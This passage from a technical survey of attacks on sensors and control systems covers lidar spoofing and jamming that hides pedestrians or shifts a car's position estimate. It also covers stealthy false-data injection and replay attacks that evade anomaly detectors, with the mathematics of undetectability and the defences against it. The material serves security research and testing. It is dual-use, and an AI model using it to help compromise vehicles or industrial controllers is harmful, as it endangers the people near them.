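It can become slow again when the chip takes samples, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain. A signal of frequency f, sampled fₛ times a second, appears at the frequency

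|f − k fₛ|, where k is f/fₛ rounded to the nearest whole number

This effect, called aliasing, also makes wagon wheels seem to turn slowly in films. At 200 samples a second, a tone at 20,010 hertz looks like an oscillation at 10 hertz, and one at exactly 20,000 hertz looks like a constant error. But if the chip's clock runs fast by a hundredth of a percent, the constant error becomes an oscillation at 2 hertz. An attacker who cannot observe the clock therefore has trouble keeping the error constant.

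If the tilt reading of the balancing robot from the first section is wrong by a constant 1 degree, the robot settles at a lean of 1.4 degrees. If the error instead switches between +1 and −1 degree at every step, the lean stays within about half a degree once the robot has settled, because each push partly undoes the previous one. A budget of 1 degree permits both errors, so the guarantee has to allow for the constant one. With a threat model based on physics, the tester would first check whether sound can produce a constant error.

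Attacks like this can still do serious damage. Xu and colleagues describe false motion readings that make drones crash, and others that make a camera's stabiliser blur the picture until the vision software misidentifies objects in it.

Xiao and colleagues call such weaknesses out-of-band vulnerabilities because the sensor responds to something outside its intended range. Some involve the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency. A very bright light drives an optical sensor to its maximum output, and microphones pick up ultrasound that people cannot hear. Others involve a different kind of signal. Sound disturbs gyroscopes, laser light can inject voice commands into microphones, and wires inside a device act as antennas. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference, without laser light, can disrupt a lidar's receiving circuits and beam steering.

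None of this appears on a sensor's data sheet, so the approach has a weakness that a size budget doesn't. It covers only the physical attacks that somebody has thought of. Xiao and colleagues try to make the search for attacks systematic with a table of the possible conversions between seven kinds of physical signal, from acoustic to thermal. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of conversions leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical output. For instance, a laser pointed at a microphone heats it, the heat causes movement, and the movement becomes a voltage. The table helps to find candidate chains, but measurement is needed to learn whether a given chain is strong enough to matter.

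### Lidar: from ten false points to six thousand

Researchers have measured the limits of lidar attacks more thoroughly than those of any other kind, so lidar is the best example of this approach in practice. The first attack, in 2015, caught the lidar's pulses and sent them back. The returned light always arrived late, so the false objects could not appear closer to the lidar than the attacker was. In 2017 another group avoided this limit by predicting when the next pulse would come, but its attack could create only about ten points.

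Cao and colleagues raised the number of false points to 60, but this alone did not fool the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It reported no obstacle when they placed recorded false points at 100 different angles around the car, or when they tried 100 random shapes. Optimising the points' positions raised the success rate to 30%, and adding a broad search for good starting positions raised it to 75%. In a simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another waiting at a traffic light indefinitely. Their attacker had full access to the detector, and they added the false points to recorded scans by computer instead of firing a laser at a car on the road.

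Sixty points were enough, even though a real car at close range returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A car mostly hidden behind another also returns few points, and detectors had learned to accept such sparse cars without checking that anything was in front of them. By exploiting this, an attacker with no access to the detector succeeded about 80% of the time against three designs. Sun and colleagues also used the same physics for defence. If laser beams have passed through the space that a car supposedly occupies, the car is not there. Checking for this reduced the success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector reduced it to 2.3%.

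By then the equipment had improved to 200 points across 10 degrees. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) created more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. Their false points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans, which is accurate enough to draw a recognisable car or person. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a flaw in the detector. Sato and colleagues also warn that defences may fail if they assume false cars look different from real ones.

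### What random timing changed

That result came from the VLP-16, a 2016 model that earlier researchers had used almost exclusively. Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars and found that many of the newer ones vary the timing of their pulses at random. One sends pulses in pairs with a varying interval, called a fingerprint, and ignores echoes whose interval is wrong. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. If a pulse comes 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than expected, the false point lands 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it.

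| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points created | Can the attacker choose their shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | none | 6,523 | yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | no |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | random timing | 28 | no |
| Intel L515 (2019) | random timing | 321 | no |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | random timing | 19,182 | no |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | random timing | 3,203 | no |
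| Hesai XT32 (2020) | fingerprint | 113 | no |

In these measurements by Sato and colleagues, the VLP-16 was the only lidar on which the attacker could draw a chosen shape. On the VLP-32c, false points came in pairs at equal distances, because the attacker's beam hit both receivers. The Horizon registered the most false points, but they were scattered at random. A tester who simulates a neat false car on a modern lidar is therefore testing an attack that nobody had shown to be possible on these models.

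Randomizing when a lidar fires gives less protection against an attacker who wants to hide objects, because that attacker does not need to know the timing. A rapid stream of pulses drowns out the true echoes and scatters a real object's points to random distances. Sato and colleagues used this to remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. On most newer lidars, the attacker could still hide objects but could no longer create fake ones.

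Fingerprints resisted this flood of pulses at first. Rapid pulses sometimes match the secret interval by accident, and denser pulses match it more often, but they also make the laser overheat and lose power. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reduced the overheating by using partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. They removed at least 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high from two fingerprinted models. Heat still limited the attack. On the XT32, the share of points removed fell to 58% when they widened the window to 40 degrees, and to 38% at 60 degrees. The defender faces a similar limit, because more elaborate fingerprints need more laser light, which can harm people's eyes.

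### Tests at driving speed

Until then, nearly all these attacks had taken place at a range of a few metres, against lidars that stood still or moved at walking pace. In the same work, Sato and colleagues drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h. Their attack device stood beside the road and tracked the lidar from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the device and 2 metres from the lane.

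With a Livox Horizon lidar on the roof, the attack made the detector miss the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs roughly that distance to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 30 metres.

The attack on a fingerprinted lidar, the Hesai AT128, made a visible difference only at longer distances. At 60 km/h it succeeded every time beyond 40 metres and half the time between 20 and 30 metres, but in the closer range the detector also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack.

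| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |

A human drove the car in these runs. Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, another open-source system. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car, though it normally stopped 7 metres away, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The test site did not allow higher speeds, and the vehicle used the older VLP-32c lidar. No run combined a modern lidar, road speed and software driving the car, so the evidence for a crash at 60 km/h is indirect. Whether a car's other sensors would have prevented the collisions is a separate question.

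These tests also show which practical limits belong in a threat model. The road was straight and flat, the attacker knew the height of the lidar, and the device could aim only from side to side. Sato and colleagues argue that the road conditions are a minor restriction, because cars drive fast mainly on such roads. They also expect that an attacker could widen the beam vertically to cope with bumps, though this would require bulkier equipment.

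### Moving the car on its own map

A lidar also tells the car where it is. The software compares each scan with a map or with earlier scans and looks for the position that fits best, which engineers call scan matching. It computes a correction to its current guess:

correction = H⁻¹ b

The vector b adds up the mismatches between the scan and the map, and the matrix H measures how firmly the points fix the position in each direction. Suppose only 50 points, all on one façade, fix the car's position along the road, so H is 50 in that direction. If an attacker makes the façade appear 4 metres from its true place, b is 50 × 4 = 200, and the estimated position moves by 200/50 = 4 metres. With another 450 points on other buildings, H would be 500 and the error would be only 200/500 = 0.4 metres.

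Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) worked out in *SLAMSpoof* where along a route a spoofing attack would do most harm. They looked for places where the lidar points that matter most for localization all lie in one sector, so that a single laser can reach them. In outdoor tests, they caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres in three widely used localization programs. For comparison, a car can touch the lane marking after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway. They assumed that the vehicle had a fixed route, as an automated bus does, and located itself by lidar alone.

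Surroundings with many buildings offered some protection until the following year. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shaped the false wall to pull the estimate in one consistent direction, and moved the wall back and forth. This worked in urban and indoor settings, even against a program that also used motion sensors, where earlier attacks had no effect. The wall must stay within the lidar's range. It also must not jump too far from one scan to the next, or the victim's software will discard it as an outlier. Because this second limit depends on the software, it's hard to describe the attacker by sensor physics alone.

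The same work proposes a defence that compares the car's movement as measured by the lidar with its movement as measured by the motion sensors, which laser light does not affect. The defence detected the localization errors with more than 90% accuracy. Injecting a wall of a chosen shape also requires a lidar with predictable timing, so, judging by the 2023 measurements, many newer models should resist this version of the attack.

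### Getting the true echoes back

In 2026 two groups used further physical limits to defend lidars against flooding, also called jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true echoes still reach the sensor. A lidar normally records the light arriving over time, keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. Many lidars also listen in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the device by the time it arrives, so it produces the same pattern in all receivers, whereas true echoes differ from one direction to the next. Subtracting the common pattern did not work well enough, so the group trained a neural network to separate the attack signal from the true echoes. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar stood still and 73% when it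 was moving.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a chip with a stronger fingerprint. It varies the relative strength of the two pulses in a pair as well as the interval between them. The lidar accepts an echo only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ η

where Δt and r are the interval and strength ratio that it sent, Δt′ and r′ are the ones that came back, and τ and η are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. A flood of pulses may match the interval by chance but will rarely match both. Under attack, the prototype kept 73% of its points, compared with none when the fingerprint was off.

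This is only a proof of concept. Nonaka and colleagues worked indoors, tested one kind of attack, and applied the strength check afterwards to data from two separate scans. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably try something else.

### Whether measured limits last

One objection is that these limits go out of date. The number of false points rose from about 10 in 2017 to 60, 200, 4,000 and then more than 6,000 by 2023, and the range rose from 10 metres to 110 in two years. If a manufacturer had shown in 2020 that its car could cope with 200 false points, that result would soon have been worthless. Cao and colleagues pointed out that better equipment would probably create more than their 60 points. Limits can also move in the defender's favour, as they did with the new lidars, and make an old test needlessly strict.

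Defenders of the physical view can reply that only some limits depend on the attacker's equipment. Over time, attacks will involve more points, stronger lasers and more accurate aiming, and they will become cheaper. But no equipment will make light travel faster, or reveal a random interval before the lidar has generated it. A tester can treat these lasting limits as fixed and vary the others until the system fails, much as Cao and colleagues compared attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. A result such as "this car copes with up to 3,000 false points within 40 degrees" remains true when lasers improve, and anyone can check whether attackers have exceeded that limit.

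This is a good reply for known channels, and it makes the physical view more useful for testing than it would seem from a single number. It does not help against a channel that nobody has discovered, and a size limit is still better there. Even the lasting limits need careful wording. A random fingerprint stops an attacker from inventing an echo, but not from capturing the lidar's own pulse and sending it back. Nonaka and colleagues say other defences are necessary against that attack. The returned pulse carries the right fingerprint, but it still arrives too late to make an object appear closer than the attacker.

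## The view that the attacker should be limited by the system's dynamics and by detection

Researchers in secure control, the branch of control theory that studies attacks, usually assume that an attacker who has taken over a sensor's connection can send any number. The anomaly detector limits the attacker, because a reading that doesn't fit the plant's equations produces a large residual and sets off the alarm. The worst case is the most damaging stealthy attack, meaning one that the detector can hardly tell from normal operation. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) argues that undetected attacks deserve this attention because many systems start their recovery measures only after an alarm.

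### The worst case as an optimisation

In simplified notation, the attacker solves this problem:

max over a(0), …, a(T) of |x(T)|

subject to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

received reading = C x(t) + v(t) + a(t)

|r(t)| ≤ τ at every step

The false data a(t) may be of any size, but only in the sensors that the attacker has compromised. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* treats the attack as a control problem. The attacker acts as a second controller of the same plant, with the alarm threshold as a constraint, and the solution gives the set of states and estimation errors that the attacker can reach under that constraint.

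*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* replaces the last constraint with a probability, so that the attack may raise the chance of an alarm by no more than a small amount at each step. Its equations also make clear where the danger lies. Let Δe be the change that the attack causes in the error of the state estimate, and Δr the change it causes in the residual. Then

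Δe(t) = A Δe(t−1) − K Δr(t)

This equation no longer contains the false data. The attacker has to keep Δr small, but the plant's dynamics, A, act on any existing error. If A shrinks errors, the attacker must keep disturbing the residual to maintain one. If A enlarges them, one tiny disturbance is enough to start an error that grows without any further change to the residual.

### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

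Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, sort attacks by three resources. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system beforehand. Disclosure resources are the signals the attacker can read during the attack, and disruption resources are the signals or physical parts the attacker can change. Together they form an "attack space" in which each attack has a place:

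| Attack | Model knowledge | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | none | nothing | blocks sensor or actuator signals |
| Replay | none for the false data | the signals to be replayed | the same signals, often with physical sabotage |
| Bias injection | how the system settles under a constant error | nothing | some sensors or actuators |
| Zero-dynamics | exact model of the plant | nothing | actuators, in the simplest case |
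| Covert | plant, controller and detector | all signals | all sensors and actuators |

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and later sends them in place of the true ones, as Stuxnet did. This can topple the balancing robot without any other sabotage. The controller keeps responding to old readings, so it doesn't correct the robot's current lean, which grows by a fifth per step until the robot falls. The residual looks normal because the recorded readings are consistent with the commands the controller sends in response to them.

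Bias injection adds a constant false amount. Teixeira and colleagues look for the bias that moves the plant furthest in steady state while keeping the steady-state residual below the threshold. The little robot's Kalman filter adapts to a constant bias, so the residual eventually shifts by only about a third of the bias. If the detector allows a shift of 0.1 degrees, the attacker can add 0.3 degrees, and the robot settles at a lean of about 0.4 degrees. The attacker has to introduce the bias slowly, because the filter needs time to adapt and a sudden bias would appear in the residual at full size.

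A zero-dynamics attack moves the plant in a way that leaves no trace in the readings. The attacker chooses a pattern of false commands g and multiplies it by a fixed number λ at every step:

a(t) = g λᵗ

The pattern and the number λ come from the plant's equations, and together they make the attack's effects cancel at every sensor. If λ is less than 1 in absolute value, the attack fades and does little harm. If it is greater than 1, the hidden motion grows until something overflows, empties or breaks. The attacker doesn't need to read any signals, but an inaccurate model of the plant spoils the cancellation.

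The covert attack requires the most resources. The attacker adds their own commands to the controller's, computes how those commands will change the sensor readings, and subtracts that change from the readings. The controller then receives the readings it would have received without the attack, while the attacker drives the plant to whatever state they choose.

### Four attacks on a set of water tanks

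Teixeira and colleagues tried four of these attacks on a real laboratory process with two pumps and four tanks. Each pump fills one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side, and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. The controller ran on a remote computer and communicated with the process over a wireless network. An attack counted as successful if a tank overflowed or ran dry.

The denial-of-service attack dropped 90% of the packets from both sensors at random, and the controller used the last reading it had received. The residual rose but stayed below the threshold, and the water levels hardly changed. A frozen reading would have toppled the balancing robot, but the tanks were held at a constant level, so the controller could use an old reading until the next packet arrived.

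In the replay attack, the attacker stole the contents of an upper tank without setting off an alarm. The attacker began replaying one sensor's old readings about 90 seconds into the run, opened the tank's tap 10 seconds later, and had emptied the tank by 180 seconds. The replay continued for another 100 seconds while the controller, with the tap closed, brought the levels back to normal.

In the bias attack, the false amounts on one pump and one sensor grew slowly from 70 seconds onwards. An upper tank overflowed at about 225 seconds, again without an alarm. The sensor's bias was growing towards 9.42, in a process whose levels range from 0 to 30. A size budget large enough to allow this attack would also allow false readings of that size at any moment and in any direction, and most of those would trigger the detector immediately.

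The zero-dynamics attack changed only the two pump commands. Suppose one pump delivers too little water and the upper tank it feeds begins to drain. The lower tank beneath then receives less water from above, and the attacker makes up the difference with the other pump. That pump now sends too much water into the second upper tank, so the attacker must cut the first pump further. The levels in the lower tanks stay the same while those in the upper tanks move apart faster and faster. An upper tank was empty 25 seconds after the attack began. A pump then reached its limit, and the false commands no longer matched the plant's behaviour. The residual rose sharply past the threshold and set off the alarm, but the tank had already emptied.

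These runs show that the attacks still work with real pumps, real noise and a lossy network. They are weaker evidence about detection, because Teixeira and colleagues chose part of the alarm threshold for illustration. A tighter threshold might have revealed some of the attacks earlier, but with more false alarms.

### When no detector can find the attack

A better detector would not help against every attack. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked which attacks escape every possible detector of a linear plant without noise. Write y(x₀, a, t) for the readings that result from starting state x₀ and attack a. An attack is undetectable if and only if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

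y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The attacked plant produces exactly the readings that an undisturbed plant would have produced from a different starting point, so a detector that raised an alarm for the attacked plant would also raise one for the undisturbed plant.

They turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Let the matrices F and D mark the parts of the plant and the sensors that the attacker can change. An undetectable attack exists if and only if there are a number λ, a nonzero state x and an attack pattern g such that

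λx = A x + F g and 0 = C x + D g

The first equation describes a motion that follows the plant's dynamics and scales by λ at each step. The second requires the attack to cancel that motion in all the readings. Control engineers call such hidden motion the zero dynamics of the system. For a balancing robot where the attacker can change only the tilt reading, λ = 1.2, x = 1 and g = −1 satisfy both equations.

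A detector that checks each moment separately is much easier to evade. The robot has a single tilt sensor, and any reading is a possible tilt, so such a detector could never flag one. A detector that uses a model of the dynamics can at least check whether each reading is consistent with the previous ones.

Defenders can also add a secret random signal to the motor commands and check that its effect appears in the sensor readings. This exposes a replay, because old recordings contain the effect of a different signal. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that it does not expose the attacks in their theorem. In a linear system, the signal's effect adds to all the other effects on the readings, so an attacker who subtracts a growing amount from the true tilt reading leaves the signal's effect unchanged.

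The theorem assumes that the plant's initial state is unknown. In *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) studied detectors that have reliable information about this state, for example that a vehicle was stationary when switched on. If the full initial state is known, an attack is undetectable only if it does not change the sensor readings at all. Some systems permit such attacks, because an attacker who can change both the plant and the sensors may be able to cancel every effect on the readings from the first step. Real systems also have noise, which can hide the start of an attack.

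### The attack on the balancing robot

Let the attacker subtract from each tilt reading the amount

s(t) = 0.01 × 1.2ᵗ

This starts at a hundredth of a degree and grows exactly as an uncorrected lean would. The controller receives the reading of a fictitious robot whose tilt is e(t) = x(t) − s(t). Since s(t+1) = 1.2 s(t), the fictitious tilt follows

e(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) − 1.2 s(t) + noise = 1.2 e(t) + u(t) + noise

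The command is −0.7 times the received reading, so e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + noise, which is the same closed loop as before the attack. The controller keeps the fictitious robot upright, and the real one leans by s(t) plus the usual small wobble.

| Step | Time | Amount subtracted, and true lean apart from wobble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.01° |
| 13 | 0.5 s | 0.11° |
| 22 | 0.9 s | 0.55° |
| 34 | 1.4 s | 4.9° |
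| 42 | 1.7 s | 21° |

The lean passes 5 degrees at step 35, and by step 42 the robot has failed the 250-step test from the first section. A budget of 0.1 degrees would rule out this attack from step 13 onward, and a budget of half a degree would do so from step 22. The certificates for those budgets remain valid, but they do not cover an attacker who can keep increasing the error.

The attack barely changes the residual. The residual's average shifts by 0.01 degrees at the first step, 0.004 at the second and 0.002 at the third, then by a negligible amount. The attack is therefore easiest to detect at the beginning, before it has done any harm.

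### Stealth against one detector

Many researchers define stealth by the detector that the system actually has. A popular choice is the chi-squared detector, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) uses throughout. It squares the residuals, weights them by their normal scatter and adds them up:

z(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. The alarm goes off when z exceeds a threshold. Without an attack, z follows a known distribution, so the designer can choose the false-alarm rate exactly. With one sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so a threshold of 9 is the three-sigma rule from the first section.

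An attacker who can read the true measurement can cancel it and produce any residual they choose. If they make every residual 2.9 standard deviations in the same direction, the detector raises no alarm. With robot noise that has a standard deviation of 0.07 degrees, the robot then passes 20 degrees after about 15 steps instead of 42. But residuals that large are rare in normal operation, and several in a row almost never occur, so a detector that averaged the last five would catch the attack immediately. A test against this attacker therefore measures the weakness of one detector, and the result may change when the designer replaces that detector.

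*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* considers a wider range of detectors, which sum weighted squared residuals over a window that may be short or may extend back to the start. But squaring removes the sign of the residuals, and a detector that kept it could distinguish a steady drift from large scatter.

### Stealth against any detector

An attack is strictly stealthy if no possible detector is more likely to raise an alarm under attack (its hit rate) than in normal operation (its false-alarm rate). A detector that ignores the readings and raises alarms at random has equal rates, so no detector can do better than random against such an attack.

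Strict stealth is rarely attainable, so Khazraei and colleagues also define an attack as ε-stealthy if no detector's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε, at any time after the attack begins. Checking every detector is impossible, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence sets a limit for all of them. Let P be the probability distribution of the received readings in normal operation and Q their distribution under attack, with densities p and q. The divergence is

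D(Q‖P) = E [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) ], with y drawn from Q

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Processing the readings, whether with a filter, a neural network or anything else, can never increase it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

Take the attack on the little robot, and suppose that when it begins, the filter's uncertainty about the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. From then on, the readings are what an undisturbed robot would have produced if its tilt had been 0.01 degrees lower at the start. The attack changes nothing else. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is their squared distance divided by twice the variance:

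D ≤ 0.01² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.005

Later readings contain only this starting difference and ordinary noise, so the divergence never exceeds 0.005, however long the attack lasts. By Pinsker's inequality, no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.05. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore detect this attack at most 6% of the time. Khazraei and colleagues use a different inequality, √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), which gives a slightly looser limit of 0.07.

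The attacker can make the gap smaller by starting at 0.001 degrees instead of 0.01, which reduces the limit to 0.005 and delays the fall by only about 13 steps, or half a second. The defender gains little by knowing the starting tilt exactly. With sensor noise and disturbances of about 0.07 degrees, which correspond to the filter's uncertainty of 0.1, the limit for the original attack rises only to just under 0.1.

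### Whether evidence may build up over time

An earlier definition by Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, is more permissive. It has the same notion of strict stealth, but it measures weaker degrees of stealth by the divergence per time step:

D / k ≤ ε in the long run, where k is the number of steps

If a detector must keep its rate of missed attacks below a fixed level, its false-alarm rate can fall at best exponentially with the number of steps k, and the divergence per step determines how fast. Bai and colleagues therefore call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's false-alarm rate falls faster than about e^(−εk). They applied the definition to attacks on commands, but it also works for false readings.

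Khazraei and colleagues object that the total divergence can then grow without limit, so a detector that runs for long enough will eventually find the attack. For example, with the same noise as before, a constant bias of 0.05 degrees on the robot's reading adds about 0.009 to the divergence at each step, so the attack is ε-stealthy in the earlier sense for ε = 0.01. If a detector averages all the residuals since the attack began and has a hit rate of 90%, its false-alarm rate after ten seconds is still about 19%, which is too high to be useful in practice. After a minute it is about 3 in 100,000. The growing attack that tips the robot over, by contrast, is no easier to detect after an hour than after a second, at least in the linear model.

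The right definition for a test depends on how long the attack has to last. A detector that takes a minute to find an attack doesn't matter to an attacker who can cause a crash in two seconds, but it does matter to a thief who wants to draw a little water from a pipeline every day. The per-step definition also allows a tester to compare attacks on systems where a strictly stealthy attacker can do no damage. Bai and colleagues proved that this is true of the systems they studied, which did not include systems with zero dynamics. In the systems they studied, the greatest possible damage increases with ε.

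### Perfectly attackable systems

The attack on the robot works because the plant is unstable and the attacker controls the only sensor. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gave the general condition for such an attack to work on a linear system with a Kalman filter, a standard optimal controller and a failure detector. One of the paper's proofs was wrong, but the statement was correct, and Mo later posted a sketch of a new proof. Later authors call a system perfectly attackable if a stealthy attack can make the error grow without limit.

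The condition uses the plant's modes. A mode is a pattern v in the state that the plant, left alone, multiplies by a fixed number λ at every step:

A v = λ v

A mode with eigenvalue λ and eigenvector v is unstable if |λ| > 1. It appears in the sensor readings as C v, which has one entry per sensor. The system is perfectly attackable if and only if there is an unstable mode for which the attacker has compromised every sensor with a nonzero entry in C v. The uncompromised sensors then give no information about the growing error. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) states essentially the same condition for attacks that continue over time.

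The little robot has one mode, with λ = 1.2, and one sensor. Adding a second tilt sensor makes the attack easier to detect if the attacker can falsify only the first, because the mode affects both readings. The readings then differ by s(t), and by step 20 the difference is 0.38 degrees, almost four times its normal scatter, while the robot is still nearly upright. Adding a battery voltage sensor would not help, because its entry in C v is zero. For a linear plant, *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) finds the smallest number of sensors an attacker needs by counting the nonzero entries in C v for each unstable mode and taking the lowest count.

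*Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) also applies the condition to networks in which each sensor node makes its own state estimate and exchanges it with its neighbours. A second detector compares these estimates, so an attack that could evade one node's own detector must also cause matching errors in the neighbours' estimates, unless the attacker controls the links between them.

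### The same attack on a stable plant

Now replace 1.2 by 0.9 in the robot's equation. The plant is stable, like a pendulum that hangs down instead of standing up. To remain hidden, the injected amount must follow the new dynamics:

s(t) = 0.01 × 0.9ᵗ

The error starts at 0.01 degrees and falls to 0.0035 after ten steps and 0.0003 after 34. The attack is as hard to detect as before, but its effect fades. An attacker who wants a lasting error has to keep adding to it, and each addition disturbs the residual. In the equation for Δe, with the filter gain of 0.6 that suits this plant, a residual change of at most ρ at each step allows an error of at most 0.6ρ / (1 − 0.9) = 6ρ. If the detector raises no alarm for changes of up to 0.1 degrees, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.6 degrees. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) derives a general bound of this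 kind for systems that do not allow unlimited damage, and much of secure control concerns such guarantees.

Plants with a multiplier of exactly 1 lie on the border between stable and unstable. A car's position along the road is an example, since a car moved a metre forward stays there. A false offset in the position neither grows nor fades by itself, but small additions to it accumulate. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* counts such modes as unstable. Each addition may be small enough to pass for noise, but the evidence grows with each one, so the attack may satisfy the per-step definition of stealth and fail the stricter one.

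Stability protects only against attackers who are confined to the sensors. Someone who also controls the motors can carry out a covert attack on the stable plant. For example, they could add a push of 1 degree per step, which makes the tilt approach 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 degrees, and subtract the computed tilt from the readings as it grows, so that the controller receives nothing unusual. Anyone who claims that a system is not perfectly attackable should therefore state which channels the attacker was allowed to change.

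### What the attacker has to know, and whether stealth is the right limit

Early work on these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the controller and the filter gain as well as the plant. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) proved that for linear plants, knowing the matrices A and C is enough. For the little robot, the attacker would have to know only the number 1.2 and that the sensor measures tilt. The attacker can then compute s(t) in advance, without reading any measurements.

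A slightly wrong model doesn't necessarily defeat the attack either. If the attacker believes that the multiplier is 1.21, the fictitious robot is subject to an extra disturbance of 0.01 s(t) per step. When the real robot leans by 5 degrees, the disturbance is 0.05 degrees, less than the ordinary noise of a single step. A detector that adds up evidence across steps has a better chance than before, but it has only about seven more steps before the robot passes 20 degrees.

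Real plants are nonlinear, which makes attacks harder. Khazraei and Pajic found that an attacker who knows the dynamics, the commands and the exact state can still evade every detector under two conditions. First, with the controller running, two copies of the system that start in different states must converge quickly. Second, without the controller, two copies that start close together and receive the same commands must move far apart. If the attacker knows less, its stealth depends on how accurate that knowledge is. Designers normally want the fast convergence in the first condition, but it also makes the readings settle quickly into a normal pattern after the attack begins. Khazraei and colleagues had already derived similar conditions for systems that rely on cameras.

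The theory's strongest assumption may be that the attacker can set the sensor's signal to exact values. An attacker with access to the internal network can do that, but one with a loudspeaker can hardly make a gyroscope's error grow by precisely a fifth at each step, and aliasing may turn the intended error into an oscillation. The theory identifies the weak point, but whether an attacker can exploit it from outside the machine depends on the sensor's physics.

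An attacker does not always have a reason to remain undetected. The thief at the water tanks did, because an alarm would have brought someone to close the tap, but an attacker who wants the robot to fall may not. In a model that puts no limit on the motors, a single false reading of 30 degrees makes the controller push by 21 degrees in one step. The very large residual sets off the alarm at once, but by the time a backup controller takes over, it is too late to keep the robot from falling. The constraint |r(t)| ≤ τ excludes this attack from the worst case even though it is quicker and simpler than any stealthy one. Detection is a sensible limit where an alarm leads to a response in time, and a tester has to establish that for the particular machine before relying on it.

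## What secure control can guarantee, and under which assumptions

An attacker who doesn't mind setting off alarms can send false readings of any size. Secure control still offers a guarantee against such an attacker if they control only a few sensors. In a sparse attack, the attacker corrupts at most s sensors but may change their readings in any way. The defender knows s, or an upper limit for it, but not which sensors are corrupted.

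### Recovering the state from partly false readings

A plant is observable through a set of sensors if their readings over enough time steps determine its whole state. A car's position and speed are observable through a position sensor alone, since two successive positions also give the speed. A speedometer alone is not enough, because it would give the same readings wherever the car started.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that when an attacker corrupts at most s sensors, the defender can recover the exact state if and only if the plant stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, a property they call 2s-sparse observability. The theorem assumes no noise and an attacker who has access to the same sensors throughout.

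The proof is short. Put the readings of all sensors over several steps into one long list Y, and subtract the known effect of the commands. Then

Y = O x + E

where x is the state at the first of these steps, the matrix O turns a state into the readings it would produce, and E contains the false amounts, which are zero for every intact sensor. Suppose that two explanations, (x, E) and (x′, E′), fit the same readings, each with at most s false sensors. Subtracting one from the other gives

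O (x − x′) = E′ − E

The right side is nonzero for at most 2s sensors, s from each explanation. The states x and x′ produce identical readings in all other sensors. But the plant is observable through those sensors, so x and x′ must be the same state.

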